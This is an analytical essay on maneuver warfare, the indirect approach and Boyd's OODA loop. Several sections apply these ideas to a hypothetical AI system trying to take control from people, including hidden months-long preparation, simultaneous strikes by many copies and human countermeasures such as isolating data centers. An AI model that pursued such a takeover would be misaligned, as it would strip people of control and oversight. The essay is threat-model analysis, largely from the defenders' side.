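# Maneuver warfare, the indirect approach and tempo: can a fast attacker leave a defender no time to adapt?

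## What maneuver warfare is, and why it comes up in the debate over AI

Maneuver warfare tries to win by breaking the enemy's ability to act as a whole, through fast, concentrated and unexpected blows. Attrition warfare, its counterpart, tries to win by destroying enemy forces faster than the enemy can replace them. Two twentieth-century writers did much to shape the idea of maneuver warfare. Basil Liddell Hart, a British military historian, argued for an "indirect approach", and John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, described conflict as a continuous loop of observation, orientation, decision and action. The U.S. Marine Corps adopted maneuver warfare as its doctrine in 1989 and set it out again in *Warfighting* (1997), a short manual that the Corps' commandant expected every Marine to read. The subject comes up in the debate over AI because AI systems could plausibly be faster than people,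 and maneuver warfare is largely a theory of what a force can gain from speed.

In an invented example, two armies face each other along a 100-kilometer front, each with twelve brigades of a few thousand soldiers. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads ten brigades along the line, one to every ten kilometers, and keeps two in reserve some way behind. The attacker thins out most of its line and masses six brigades opposite a single defending one. Although the armies are the same size, the attacker outnumbers the defender six to one on that stretch and breaks through by noon.

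From then on, timing matters more than the number of troops. The attacker has staged feints elsewhere, so the defending headquarters gets alarming reports from several places at once and needs until evening to work out which one describes the real attack. The two brigades in the rear spend the night on the road. By the time they arrive, the attacker is forty kilometers behind the line and holds the roads that carry fuel and shells to the other nine brigades. Those nine have hardly fired a shot, but they cannot stay where they are. If the two brigades had arrived by noon on the first day, they would have met a tired attacker in a narrow gap and might have limited the breakthrough to a dent in the line.

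The attacker also took a risk. Its other six brigades had to cover nearly the whole front, and a defender who struck there first could have done the same to the attacker. The U.S. Marine Corps acknowledges that success by maneuver is often out of proportion to the effort, and that for the same reason, maneuver done incompetently carries a greater chance of catastrophic failure.

### Attrition and maneuver

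Attrition warfare is like a price war in which two shops sell below cost until one runs out of money. The richer shop wins, and anyone who had seen both sets of accounts could have guessed the result. The Marine Corps similarly describes attrition warfare as a test of strength in which force ratios matter most, results are roughly proportional to effort, and commanders measure progress by damage, body counts and captured ground. Armies that thought they were larger and better equipped have often chosen this approach.

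Maneuver would be the smaller shop signing an exclusive contract with its rival's only supplier. The rival would still have its building, staff and customers, but nothing to sell. In *The Conduct of War*, the manual's last chapter, the Marine Corps describes the military version. The aim is to "shatter the enemy's cohesion", after which the enemy's remaining tanks and guns matter little because it can no longer use them together. The destruction may still be extreme where the attack lands.

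Every real war mixes the two styles, so the Marine Corps treats them as ends of a spectrum. It puts the Western Front of the First World War and most American operations in Vietnam near the attrition end, and the German campaigns of 1939–1941 and the American landing at Inchon, Korea, in 1950 near the maneuver end. Its maneuver examples also include the Allied landing at Anzio, Italy, in 1944, which failed. "Maneuver" therefore describes what a commander attempts, whether or not it succeeds, because limiting the word to successes would make maneuver effective by definition.

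### Surprise and tempo

The Marine Corps defines surprise as a state of disorientation that follows an unexpected event and lowers the enemy's ability to resist. An enemy can be surprised despite a warning if it comes too late to be useful, as when a student hears at ten in the evening about an exam at eight the next morning. The effect wears off, and whether it happens depends at least as much on what the enemy expects as on what the attacker does.

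Tempo is the rate at which a side acts relative to the rate at which its opponent can respond. A tennis player who takes the ball early can gain tempo without running faster than her opponent, who reaches each shot a little later than the last until she fails to reach one. The U.S. Marine Corps similarly seeks a pace at which the enemy's reactions come "increasingly late". Because tempo is relative, slowing the enemy helps as much as speeding up. No side can keep up a high tempo indefinitely, and the Marine Corps expects combat to alternate between fast and slow periods.

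Tempo differs from raw speed, and the difference matters for AI. In *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence accepts that AI-supported "kill chains", the steps from spotting a target to firing at it, now close in near real time. But it holds that at the level where commanders run whole campaigns, making the decision itself faster changes nothing, and that the quality and timing of assessments matter instead. This is a strong claim, which the centre states as a principle rather than a measurement. Still, if a system decides in a second but then has to wait two days for a truck, the fast decision does little to speed up the action.

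### Breakthrough, reserves and the race against the clock

In the U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023), a breakthrough is a rupture of the enemy's forward defense, and exploitation is the operation that follows a successful attack and disorganizes the enemy in depth. A burglar achieves a breakthrough by getting the front door open, then exploits it by going through the drawers before the owner comes home. In the invented case, the breakthrough took a morning and the defender lost one of its twelve brigades, but exploitation did more damage over the following day.

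A reserve is the part of a force that a commander holds back at the start for use at a decisive moment. The U.S. Army wants a defender to counterattack quickly, with the reserve or whatever forces are at hand, before the attacker can exploit a success.

Defense in depth means positions and reserves placed one behind another, so that a single breakthrough does not decide the battle. A bank does something similar with a lock on the door, an alarm inside and a safe behind that. A good burglar may be able to beat each of them, but that takes time, and the police are on their way. The Army values obstacles because an attacker must take time to breach or bypass them, while the defender can keep firing. A force under pressure can also fall back slowly while inflicting losses, which the Army calls a delay and describes as trading space for time.

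All of this depends on the defender's reaction time, which runs from the start of an attack until the defender's countermeasure takes effect. In a house fire, it runs from the first flame, well before anyone telephones, until water reaches the fire, well after the engine has left the station. In the invented case, much of the defender's reaction time went on working out what was happening, before any trucks moved. Attackers plan around this interval. The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-90* (2019), a manual on the basic principles of attack and defense, tells commanders to work out how fast the enemy can respond, including how long enemy reserves need to reach the advancing troops, and then to act at times and places where the enemy cannot respond effectively.

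An attacker's time is also limited, because it may reach its culminating point, when it is too weak or overstretched to continue. The usual causes, according to the U.S. Army, are heavy losses, defended areas that the attacker cannot bypass, fuel and ammunition that arrive more slowly than the troops use them, and exhaustion. Most of these can stop even a winning attack, because advancing lengthens the attacker's supply lines. The attacker may recover with fresh forces, hard fighting or a pause, but a pause gives the defender more time. According to the Marine Corps, an attacker is most vulnerable to a counterattack at its culminating point.

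### The question about AI

Suppose that an AI system, or many copies of one working together, tried to take control away from people. The question here does not depend on whether any system would try.

People would start with the territory, the factories, the courts and the police. There are billions of them, and they control the power supply and the networks that an AI attacker's computers run on. The attacker may have none of these advantages at first. So people could try reshaping the contest instead of having to beat the AI at whatever it does best. A defender reshapes the contest by changing the place, the means or the rules by which the two sides fight.

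A customer who is losing an argument to a fast-talking telephone salesman can change the situation instead of trying to become a better talker. He can hang up and go to the shop in person (a change of place), ask for the offer in writing (a change of means), or rely on a law that lets customers cancel within two weeks (a change of rules). Against an AI attacker, the equivalents might be cutting a data center off from the network, going back to paper and human couriers for the most important orders, or passing an emergency law against renting computing power to the system.

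In the debate over AI, the worry is that a fast attacker might finish before the defender can adapt. Finishing usually means gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A landowner who has acquired every well in a dry valley has such an advantage on a small scale. His neighbors may still have more money and more workers than he does, but they have to do what he wants because they need his water.

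So the exact question is this: could a fast and capable AI attacker gain a decisive strategic advantage before people had changed the place, the means or the rules of the contest, and before that change had taken effect? Write F for the time the attacker needs to finish and R for the defenders' reaction time, both counted from the start of the attack. The worry is that

F < R.

R is roughly the time to notice the attack, plus the time to understand it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Speed helps an attacker only if its own steps fit inside these times, since being fast does not lengthen them. Defenders can shorten R with alarms and standing orders, and lengthen F with depth and obstacles. Even when R < F, a countermeasure that arrives in time may be too weak.

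F may be hours or minutes if the attack is counted from the first open blow, but months if it is counted from the first hidden preparation, and R then includes all the months in which nobody noticed anything. Military doctrine gives reason to prefer the longer count. The Marine Corps teaches commanders to influence events beforehand so thoroughly that, ideally, "the issue will have already been resolved" by the time the forces meet. In a campaign like that, the speed of the last blow is a poor measure of how long the defenders had to respond.

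### Three claims that often travel together

The argument that speed wins contains three separate claims:

1. The defender has weak points.
2. A faster side can find them and strike them before the defender covers them.
3. The strike ends the contest.

Stories about the German victory over France in 1940 tend to merge maneuver warfare, the indirect approach and tempo, because a fast attack on a thin sector was followed by a French collapse within weeks. But the three don't always occur together, and the debate over AI goes wrong fairly easily when people don't distinguish them.

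The claim that weak points exist is the easiest to support. Any defender who must cover a long front, or a large computer network, is weakly defended somewhere. But breaking through there may not get the attacker to anything important. The Marine Corps reserves the term "critical vulnerability" for a weakness whose exploitation does the most significant damage to the enemy's ability to resist, and it notes that exploiting other weaknesses yields only minimal gains.

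An attacker needs knowledge as well as speed to reach a weak point first. In the invented example, the attacker had to know which ten kilometers to choose, and a wrong guess would have sent six brigades into a swamp or into the defender's reserve. Moving fast does not provide that knowledge by itself, though a side that acts quickly can probe more often. The Marine Corps admits that critical vulnerabilities can be hard to identify, and advises commanders who cannot find one to exploit any weakness until a decisive opportunity appears. That may be good advice, but following it takes time and shows the defender that an attack is under way.

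Most of the disagreement is probably over whether the strike ends the contest. A fast, well-aimed and successful blow can still leave the defender with the means to go on. The Marine Corps warns that most enemy systems have no single center that everything else depends on, and that where one exists, the enemy will protect it well. An attacker therefore often has to strike several lesser targets, at once or in sequence. Each further target adds to the risk of reaching the culminating point, where the attacker is too weak to continue the offensive. An AI attacker able to run many copies might find simultaneous strikes easier than a human army does, though.

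Moderate doubts about each claim add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give a single strike about a 51 percent chance of success. These numbers are only an illustration, and they don't account for repeated attempts, which improve the attacker's odds unless the first one alerts the defender.

It makes sense to take each kind of evidence separately, because each bears on a different part of the chain. Mathematical models of combat show how much concentration and speed would help under certain assumptions, and they tend to assume that the attacker knows where to strike. Campaign histories record whether a breakthrough ended a war or only moved the front, but historians choose their cases, often for the drama. Statistics on many battles reduce that problem, but their measurements are crude. In simulations and games, researchers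 can change one player's speed and hold everything else constant, which is impossible in a war. The wars since 2022 show what happens when both sides can see most of the battlefield. Records of cyber operations include times for both attacker and defender, so they come closest to measuring F and R directly, though the intruders were mostly after something much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage.

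## Attacking weak points: the indirect approach and the main effort

An attacker using maneuver has to decide where to strike. Liddell Hart gave the best-known answer in *Strategy*, which he first published in 1929 under another title and kept revising until 1967. The German army worked out how a large force could act on such an answer during a battle, and the U.S. Marine Corps later combined these ideas in a short manual.

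### Liddell Hart's indirect approach

Liddell Hart was gassed on the Western Front in the First World War, and much of his later work was a search for ways to win without that kind of slaughter. Danchev (1999), in *Liddell Hart's Big Idea*, reduces his theory to two problems, dislocation (upsetting the enemy's balance before the main blow) and exploitation (using the upset before the enemy recovers). Liddell Hart often compared this to wrestling, where trying to throw an opponent whose feet are still planted mostly tires out the wrestler who attempts it.

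In *Strategy*, Liddell Hart listed four ways to dislocate an army physically: force it to turn and face a new direction, split it, endanger its supplies, or threaten its line of retreat. Psychological dislocation is the effect of these moves on the commander's mind, above all when he suddenly realizes that he is trapped. Suppose a general's 40,000 troops face west, and at breakfast he learns that enemy tanks are on the road twenty kilometers to the east. He has lost almost nobody, but his guns point the wrong way, his fuel is on the far side of the tanks, and he has about an hour to decide whether to attack, retreat or stay put. If the news had reached him gradually over a week, he could have moved the fuel.

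To bring this about, Liddell Hart advised taking the line of least expectation and exploiting the line of least resistance. He saw these as the psychological and physical sides of the same thing, since a route stays easy only while the defender doesn't expect anyone to take it. One of his models was the Duke of Marlborough, who in 1711 faced the Ne Plus Ultra lines, a French belt of fortifications. Marlborough marched his troops back and forth until they thought he was mad. Then, in Liddell Hart's telling, he walked through the lines, and the only men he lost were a few lost to the marching.

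Liddell Hart also wanted an attacker to threaten several objectives at once. His favorite case was the Union general William Sherman, who marched through Georgia in 1864 by a route that left the Confederates unsure whether he was heading for Macon or Augusta, and later for Augusta or Savannah. To see why this helps, suppose a defender has four brigades to protect two towns and needs three to hold either one. It can't hold both, and if it splits its brigades evenly it can hold neither. The attacker can stay on a road between the towns until the defender has committed itself, and then choose which to attack. This doesn't work if the defender has six brigades, or if its four can wait in the middle and reach either town in time.

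Liddell Hart thought that perfect strategy would produce a decision "without any serious fighting". If a battle still came, he wanted a position so favorable that the battle would only finish the job. Holden Reid (2014), in *The Legacy of Liddell Hart*, points out that Liddell Hart also counted blockade as an indirect approach, one whose only risk was that it worked slowly. A navy that cuts off a country's oil for two years is attacking a weak point without any advantage in tempo.

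### Main effort, mission tactics and reserves in German practice

Liddell Hart's advice mostly suits a general planning on a map. It doesn't explain how a division of 15,000 people can use a gap that a lieutenant finds at two in the afternoon and the enemy closes at four. German officers had been working on that problem since the nineteenth century.

The main effort, in German *Schwerpunkt*, is the one action that a commander reinforces at the expense of all others. A commander with 60 guns and three regiments could give each regiment 20 guns, but all three may then get stuck. With a main effort, one regiment gets 44 guns and the others get 8 each. Those two may lose ground, and their colonels will object. A commander who gives in to the objections will end up dividing the guns evenly and have no main effort.

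Mission tactics, or *Auftragstaktik*, means that an order states the aim and leaves the method to the subordinate. In an ordinary order, a commander might tell a captain to take a certain hill at nine o'clock from the south. Under mission tactics, he would tell the captain to keep the enemy off the valley road, which the hill overlooks. If the captain then finds the hill empty and the enemy on a different road, he can use that aim to decide what to do. If he had to ask, his message might take 40 minutes to reach headquarters, the decision 30, and the reply another 40, so a gap that stayed open for an hour and a half would close before he got his answer.

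German commanders also tried to send their reserves where an attack was going well. This is hard because a stuck regiment begs for help, while one that has broken through is often too busy to ask. Helping the stuck regiment continues the fight where the enemy is best prepared, even though it feels decent. In the early 1920s, Liddell Hart had a similar idea, which he called the expanding torrent, after the way water finds a crack in a bank and widens it. He presented it as nature's own method of attack, but Danchev notes that he later admitted he had worked out the method before he thought of the water.

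### How the Marine Corps joined the ideas

The Marine Corps took up these ideas after the Vietnam War. According to *Marine Corps Maneuver Warfare*, an article published under the pen name Marinus in the Corps' professional journal, its reformers studied the Germans because they believed that the German army had fought this way very well and that no other modern army had written the method down as doctrine. The reformers' fondness for German words irritated many other Marines, and the manual's writers deliberately left those words out. In the first edition, FMFM 1 of 1989, the main effort appears as the "focus of effort".

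The U.S. Marine Corps calls enemy strengths surfaces and enemy weak points gaps. It tells commanders to avoid surfaces, go through gaps, and make a gap if they can't find one. A gap can be a place, such as the boundary between two units, or a period of time, such as the hour in which an infantry company is crossing open ground. It also depends on who is attacking, since a forest that stops tanks may let infantry through. Gaps rarely last, so units at the front search for them constantly, and support follows whichever unit finds one. The Marines describe this as pulling combat power through from the front, rather than the more usual practice of pushing it from the rear.

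Mission tactics could easily lead units to fight separate battles with no common purpose. The U.S. Marine Corps tries to prevent this with the commander's intent, the reason given with every task. One of its examples is an order to control a bridge so that the enemy cannot escape across the river. If the enemy starts wading across at a ford, the Marines there know that controlling the bridge no longer serves that purpose. Subordinates should know the intent of commanders two levels above them. In 1989 the Corps added that "to defeat the enemy" doesn't count as an intent because it conveys nothing.

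The 1989 and 1997 editions of the U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* differ over what to strike. The 1989 edition treated "center of gravity" as another name for a critical vulnerability. The 1997 edition, MCDP 1, defines a center of gravity as an important source of enemy strength, and a critical vulnerability as a weak spot through which an attacker can get at that strength. If the enemy's strength is its artillery, the vulnerability might be the one bridge used to supply it with shells.

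The later version is clearer, but it leaves the commander with a trade-off that the Corps noted in 1989, when it warned that the most critical target may not be the most vulnerable. The Marines dislike formulas, but rough numbers show the problem. Suppose that destroying the enemy's main ammunition depot would do 9 points of damage and has a 20 percent chance of success, while taking the bridge would do 6 points and has a 70 percent chance. The expected damage is then 1.8 points for the depot and 4.2 for the bridge, so a commander who considered only which target would hurt the enemy most would pick the wrong one.

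### One attack from reconnaissance to exploitation

In a hypothetical example, a division of three brigades attacks a defender on a wooded ridge. The defender's main strength is its artillery, and all its shells cross a single bridge twelve kilometers behind the front. A reserve brigade waits thirty kilometers from the bridge. The general orders the division to take the bridge so that no more shells reach the guns.

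During the night, patrols probe the whole front. They report mines and antitank guns on the southern road, a thinly held farm track in the center, and a wood in the north that looks impassable to vehicles. The general makes the center the main effort and stages a noisy feint in the south.

At 6:00 the center brigade attacks what looked like a gap and runs into guns hidden in barns. At 7:30 a company in the north finds an unguarded forestry track on the boundary between two defending regiments, each of which thought the other was watching it. The captain has no orders about the track, but he knows the division wants the bridge, so he reports it and keeps going. By 8:00 the general has moved the main effort north, and his guns, engineers and a reserve battalion follow the captain.

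The attackers will reach the bridge at noon, so F, the time they need, is 6 hours. The defending headquarters takes 3 hours to recognize the feint and another hour to get its reserve moving. At 20 kilometers an hour on the main road, the reserve would need 1.5 hours more and arrive at 11:30. R, the reaction time, would be 5.5 hours, and the attack would fail because the reserve would arrive half an hour before the attackers. But the attacking general has sent aircraft over the main road. To avoid them, the reserve has to spread out along farm tracks at 5 kilometers an hour, and it arrives at 16:00, so R is 10 hours. The attackers win the race mainly by slowing the defender down. The U.S. Marine Corps uses the term combined arms for using different weapons together so that whatever the enemy does to escape one exposes it to another.

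By 16:00 the attackers at the bridge have dug in, so the defender's reserve has to attack them. A fresh brigade crosses behind them and heads for the defender's headquarters and fuel. The guns on the ridge run out of shells in the evening, and the regiments around them pull back, though most are still in good shape.

Each idea the general used could have failed if the defender had done one thing differently.

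| Idea | What it tells the commander to do | What the defender must fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Line of least expectation | Take the route that the defender has written off | Put a few sentries on that route |
| Alternative objectives | Threaten two places for as long as possible | Guard both, or see through the feint |
| Surfaces and gaps | Probe widely and go through the weak spot | Close the gap, or turn it into a trap |
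| Main effort | Strip other sectors to strengthen one | Attack the stripped sectors |
| Mission tactics | State the aim and let subordinates find the way | Lure junior officers into fights that don't matter |
| Critical vulnerability | Hit the weak spot that leads to the enemy's strength | Keep a spare |

Some defenders do set such traps. The U.S. Marine Corps gives the example of the Soviet "fire-sack", which draws the attacker into an apparent gap. Spare supplies may matter most, though. If the artillery had kept three days' worth of shells beside the guns, losing the bridge at noon would have done little harm before the reserve arrived, however fast the attackers had moved.

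### Clausewitz on surprise and defense

The Prussian general Clausewitz accepted in *On War*, left unfinished at his death in 1831, that surprise underlies almost every military undertaking, but he doubted that it often achieves much. Surprise is easier in a small action, which takes a day or two, than in a war, which takes months to prepare and requires depots and long marches that the enemy can see. Surprise therefore tends to be harder to achieve where it would gain more.

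His examples come from the two commanders he thought best at rapid marches. In July 1760 Frederick the Great suddenly left Dresden to attack an Austrian force, gained nothing, and lost the fortress of Glatz in the meantime. In 1813 Napoleon twice turned from Dresden against the Prussian general Blücher, and both attempts were "blows in the air". Both men also had great successes, but luck helped. When Napoleon caught Blücher's army strung out over three days' march in February 1814, he didn't know how badly exposed it was. Blücher thought Cossacks were covering him, but allied headquarters had withdrawn them without telling him.

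Defenders of maneuver have a few replies. An editor of Clausewitz's text noted long ago that railways, steamships and telegraphs had greatly changed the scope for surprise. The U.S. Marine Corps also points out that an attacker can achieve surprise without hiding, by giving the enemy a clear but wrong picture or by keeping several possibilities open. Sherman's whole army, for example, was in plain view in Georgia. Still, the Corps agrees with Clausewitz that depending on surprise alone is risky.

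The argument from slow and visible preparation applies least well to an AI attacker, because copying software onto rented computers requires no depots or marches. But if the attacker also needs to run factories or power plants afterwards to achieve its goal, it might have to make many visible preparations.

Clausewitz also held that defense is the stronger form of fighting, because it is easier to keep something than to take it and any time the attacker wastes helps the defender. In 1989 the U.S. Marine Corps agreed, and added that only attack can achieve a positive aim. By 1997 it had softened this view, saying that defense tends to take less energy and that whether it is stronger depends on the situation.

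I think the better reply on the Marines' behalf is that a force can attack in the campaign and defend in the battle. In the invented case, the attackers fought hard only until they held the bridge, and then they had the advantages of defense. This works when the defender badly needs what the attacker has taken, because a defender who can do without it doesn't have to attack.

Clausewitz more broadly distrusted any theory in which a few skillful blows paralyze the enemy and spare the attacker a great battle, a view Danchev sets against Liddell Hart's hopes of a bloodless victory. Clausewitz thought experience showed that only great victories had led to great results. Liddell Hart answered that a victory that ruins the winner isn't worth much. That is a good reason to want a less ruinous way to win, but it doesn't show that one exists.

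### Mearsheimer and the charge of vagueness

The political scientist John Mearsheimer criticized the maneuver school in a 1981 article on NATO's central front in West Germany. Reformers in the United States wanted NATO to rely less on holding a line near the border and more on mobile counterattacks against Soviet columns that had broken through. Mearsheimer objected that they hardly spelled out what this would involve. An officer told to "maneuver" still needs to know which brigade falls back, how far, and who counterattacks. Mearsheimer also thought the approach was riskier than defending near the border, and politically awkward because West Germany did not want to give up its own territory.

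Marinus concedes that the reformers, who used "maneuver" to mean something deeper than movement, sometimes struggled to explain it. Their opponents joked that the reformers hoped to win by driving in circles until the enemy died of confusion. Marinus answers that maneuver warfare uses fighting to defeat an enemy through systemic disruption, which means breaking the relationships between the parts of the enemy's force.

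This mechanism only partly answers the charge, because a commander also has to know which relationship to break, and a historian has to be able to tell whether it broke. Historians could check whether intact units stopped receiving orders or worked at cross purposes before their army had suffered heavy losses. If armies mostly lost coordination after heavy losses, attrition would be the better explanation.

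Mearsheimer's 1988 book, *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History*, disputes Liddell Hart's claim to have taught the Germans the armored warfare they used in 1940. After the war Liddell Hart asked the German tank general Heinz Guderian to credit him in his memoirs, and the English edition contains a passage crediting him that the German original lacks. Azar Gat, an Israeli historian, replied in the 1990s that German officers had closely followed British writing on tanks between the wars, including Liddell Hart's.

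If German officers had learned the theory beforehand and won by applying it, their victory would be something like a test of it, but not if Liddell Hart fitted the theory to the victory afterwards. The theory could still be right even if none of them had read it. Others besides Mearsheimer have distrusted Liddell Hart's use of the past. Holden Reid credits the historian Michael Howard, a friend of Liddell Hart's, with helping to expose his abuses of history, and Danchev writes that "Liddell Hart's hypotheses ruled his proofs".

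### A rule or a definition?

Liddell Hart surveyed some 280 campaigns and concluded that attackers had rarely got effective results unless their approach was indirect enough to ensure that the opponent was not ready. He added that the indirectness was "usually physical, and always psychological". In Danchev's account, it might even be unintentional.

This makes the theory very hard to refute. Its supporters can say that a failed flank march was not indirect enough because the opponent must have been ready, and that a successful frontal charge was indirect after all because the opponent must have been unready in some way. Holden Reid finds "vagueness and elasticity" in the concept, and the elasticity is most harmful here. "Attack weakness" has the same problem if the only sign of weakness is that the attack worked, because a commander can't then use the advice to choose where to attack.

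The rule can be tested if weakness is measured from conditions before the attack. Suppose judges who don't know the outcomes rate the defenses in 100 old battles by troops per kilometer, distance to the nearest reserve, and whether the defender was on alert. If 28 of 40 attacks on weak sectors succeeded (70 percent), compared with 27 of 60 on strong sectors (45 percent), the result would support the rule. Equal success rates would count against it, however many successful flank marches the history books describe. The judges would have to rate each sector for the kind of force that attacked it, because of cases like the forest.

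"Least expectation" has a further difficulty, because the defender can read Liddell Hart too. Suppose there are two routes, a road and a mountain pass, and the defender can guard only one. These are the attacker's invented chances of success:

| | Defender guards the road | Defender guards the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the road | 20% | 90% |
| Attacker takes the pass | 60% | 10% |

If the defender always guards the road, the attacker should take the pass and win 60 percent of the time. If the defender instead guards the pass one night in three, chosen at random, and the road on the other nights, the attacker wins about 43 percent of the time by either the road (⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 90) or the pass (⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 10). In this example, the indirect approach adds 17 percentage points, and only against a predictable defender. Real defenders often are predictable, so the advice may still be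 good, but how good depends on facts about defenders that the theory doesn't include.

The same test applies to claims about AI. "A capable AI would find our weak points" fits every possible outcome, because if the AI lost, one could say it hadn't found the right ones. A more specific claim could turn out to be false, such as that an AI attacker could stop a country's electronic payments for two weeks and that the shops would run out of food before the banks had a substitute working. People can also act on the specific claim in advance, for example by checking how long a switch to cash would take.

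## Tempo and the OODA loop

John Boyd's OODA loop is the best-known explanation of why a higher tempo should win, though people still argue about what he meant by it. Boyd asked what happens to a defender when the situation keeps changing before any response can take effect, a different question from where an attacker should strike, which had been the main concern of Liddell Hart and the German officers.

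Part of the trouble is that Boyd never wrote a book. He flew fighters briefly at the end of the Korean War but, according to the historian Michael Hankins (2018), never shot down an aircraft or fired his gun in combat. He taught air tactics for six years and retired from the U.S. Air Force in 1975. He then explained his theory in briefings that lasted for hours and that he kept rewriting. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), published by the Air Force's university press two decades after his death, reproduces his slides from August 1987, one of 19 versions that its editor, Grant Hammond, had seen. Marine Corps University Press (2025) has since printed transcripts of talks Boyd gave at Quantico, Virginia, in 1989.

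### From dogfights to a theory of war

In the early 1960s Boyd and the mathematician Thomas Christie worked out a way to compare fighter aircraft. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, a set of slides by Boyd's associate Chet Richards, gives the formula at its center:

P = (T − D) / W × S

T is the engine's thrust, D the drag, W the weight and S the speed. P is the rate at which the aircraft gains energy, which the pilot can use to climb or accelerate. Suppose a fighter weighing 100 kilonewtons flies at 250 meters per second, with 80 kilonewtons of thrust and 50 of drag. P is then 75 meters per second, so the fighter could climb at that rate. In a hard turn, the drag might rise to 100 kilonewtons. P would fall to −50 meters per second, and the pilot would have to lose height or speed.

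Until about the late 1960s, designers worked mainly on gaining energy, so that fighters could fly higher and faster. In an August 1976 briefing, *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat*, Boyd argued that a fighter also had to lose energy quickly. *Fast transients* (2010), a post on Richards's blog Slightly East of New, explains that Boyd called quick switches between gaining and losing energy "fast transients". A pilot with an enemy on his tail can slow down and turn so sharply that the pursuer overshoots, even if the pursuer has a higher top speed, and then accelerate after him.

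Boyd applied the idea beyond aircraft. He ended the briefing with the message that "he who can handle the quickest rate of change survives", and he thought he saw the same pattern in very different fights. Richards lists the American F-86's success against the MiG-15 in Korea, the 1974 competition between two prototype fighters, the Israeli raid at Entebbe airport in 1976, and the German victory over France in 1940.

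The Korean case did the most to spread the idea. From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* reports that the evidence advocates of the loop cite most prominently is the F-86's kill ratio, usually given as 10 to 1. INFORMS's *Agility wins* (2010) reports that Boyd credited the F-86's cockpit, which gave a much wider view, so its pilot could better see where the enemy was and where he might go next. That may be right, but a kill ratio can't show which of several advantages produced it, and better-trained pilots could have achieved the same ratio in a worse cockpit.

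Boyd developed the general theory in *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing that covered warfare from Sun Tzu to modern guerrillas. In it he advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", getting inside his cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action.

### The stages and the links between them

In an invented example, a captain guarding a bridge at night hears engines, which is observation. His own supply trucks usually come at this hour, so he assumes the engines are theirs, which is orientation. He decides to open the barrier, then opens it.

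Orientation is the mental model through which a person interprets facts. Boyd described it on his slides as a product of genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. If the trucks turn out to be the enemy's, the captain heard them correctly but misinterpreted the sounds, which is a failure of orientation.

Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt* because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Speed can't make up for a wrong orientation, since a captain who decided faster would only have opened the barrier sooner.

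The diagram that people usually mean by "Boyd's OODA loop" came late. Boyd drew it for a four-slide briefing of June 1995, and it looks little like the familiar ring of four arrows, which he never drew. The 2018 book printed it with part missing, and the whole of it is in Air University's *Errata*. It contains three kinds of link:

- Feed-forward arrows run from observation through orientation and decision to action. Boyd labeled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". Opening the barrier tests the guess that the trucks are friendly.
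- Feedback arrows return to observation, which also takes in whatever else is happening outside. If the first truck doesn't stop where the supply trucks always stop, the captain has learned something, provided that he is still looking.
- Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation straight to action and back to observation. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road doesn't weigh options first. The captain's confidence that the trucks are friendly also guides what he observes, because it keeps him from sending a soldier to check.

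The implicit guidance arrows in Boyd's OODA diagram show how he thought a force could be fast without hurrying. An experienced person usually acts without making an explicit decision, and Boyd wanted whole organizations to work this way. The usual American response to command failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and Desert One, the failed 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, was to add sensors, computers and communications. In 1987 Boyd proposed instead to put people with different skills through many varied situations together so that they would need fewer messages, just as two paramedics who have worked together for years don't need to discuss who fetches the stretcher.

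This takes the reasoning behind mission tactics a step further. But people who share a picture of the world can also share its mistakes, a risk that Boyd's emphasis on variety only partly addresses.

Boyd found the same thing in industry. Richards and Rivera's *The OODA Loop and Lean* transcribes a note he wrote in the margin of a book about car making, in which he judged the Japanese to be "totally inside Detroit OODA loop". He attributed this to a wider orientation rather than quicker decisions, reasoning that Japanese manufacturers understood both their own way of seeing and Detroit's, while Detroit understood only its own.

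### How the opponent is supposed to fall apart

Boyd's mechanism has several steps, and each can fail separately. Suppose a defending headquarters needs six hours to respond: three to collect and sort reports, one to decide, and two to move its reserve.

At 6:00 the attackers cross a river at a mill. The headquarters knows by 9:00, orders the reserve to the mill at 10:00, and the reserve arrives at noon. But the attackers left the mill at 10:00 and took a railway junction, so the situation changed before the reserve could respond. The reserve finds a few guards and some abandoned boats.

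Its commander correctly reports that the mill is quiet, and the headquarters concludes that the attack has petered out. At 13:00 it learns that the enemy has been at the junction since the morning, and the staff argues about whether this is the same force. When the reserve gets new orders at 14:00, the attackers are already leaving the junction for a fuel depot. Each response suits a situation that has passed. Boyd defined disorientation as this kind of mismatch between the events people observe or expect and the events they have to react to.

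Then the units stop acting together. The colonel near the junction has seen tanks, so he pulls back. His neighbor holds because his last order was to hold, and the artillery is still aiming at the mill. All of them are acting sensibly on what they know. Boyd wanted an attacker to create "many non-cooperative centers of gravity", meaning parts of the enemy force that act separately. He also applied the idea to the Mongols, who were often outnumbered but seemed to their enemies to come out of nowhere and be everywhere.

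One of Boyd's slides lists the states the enemy should then experience: uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that Boyd chose this order on purpose and that each state is harder to recover from than the one before. Price acknowledges that Boyd never called the sequence a spiral. The order is plausible, but the slide isn't evidence that armies decline in that order.

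The weak point in the mechanism is the step from reacting late to collapsing, because a constant delay is a handicap that doesn't get worse by itself. Suppose the headquarters always sees the attackers three hours late, and they advance at 5 kilometers an hour. Its map then always shows them 15 kilometers behind their real position. A staff that knows this can send the reserve to where the attackers are going.

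The error grows only if the attackers are unpredictable or the delay lengthens. Boyd wanted both. He called for quicker, more irregular and less conspicuous action, and he wanted to "stretch-out" the adversary's time while compressing his own. In the example, the staff might be so embarrassed by the mill that it demands a second source for every report. That would add two hours, so its next response would come after eight hours instead of six, and the one after that might be later still.

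Boyd's strongest claim is about how people and organizations behave under pressure, so showing that an attacker can move faster than a defender's reserves doesn't establish it.

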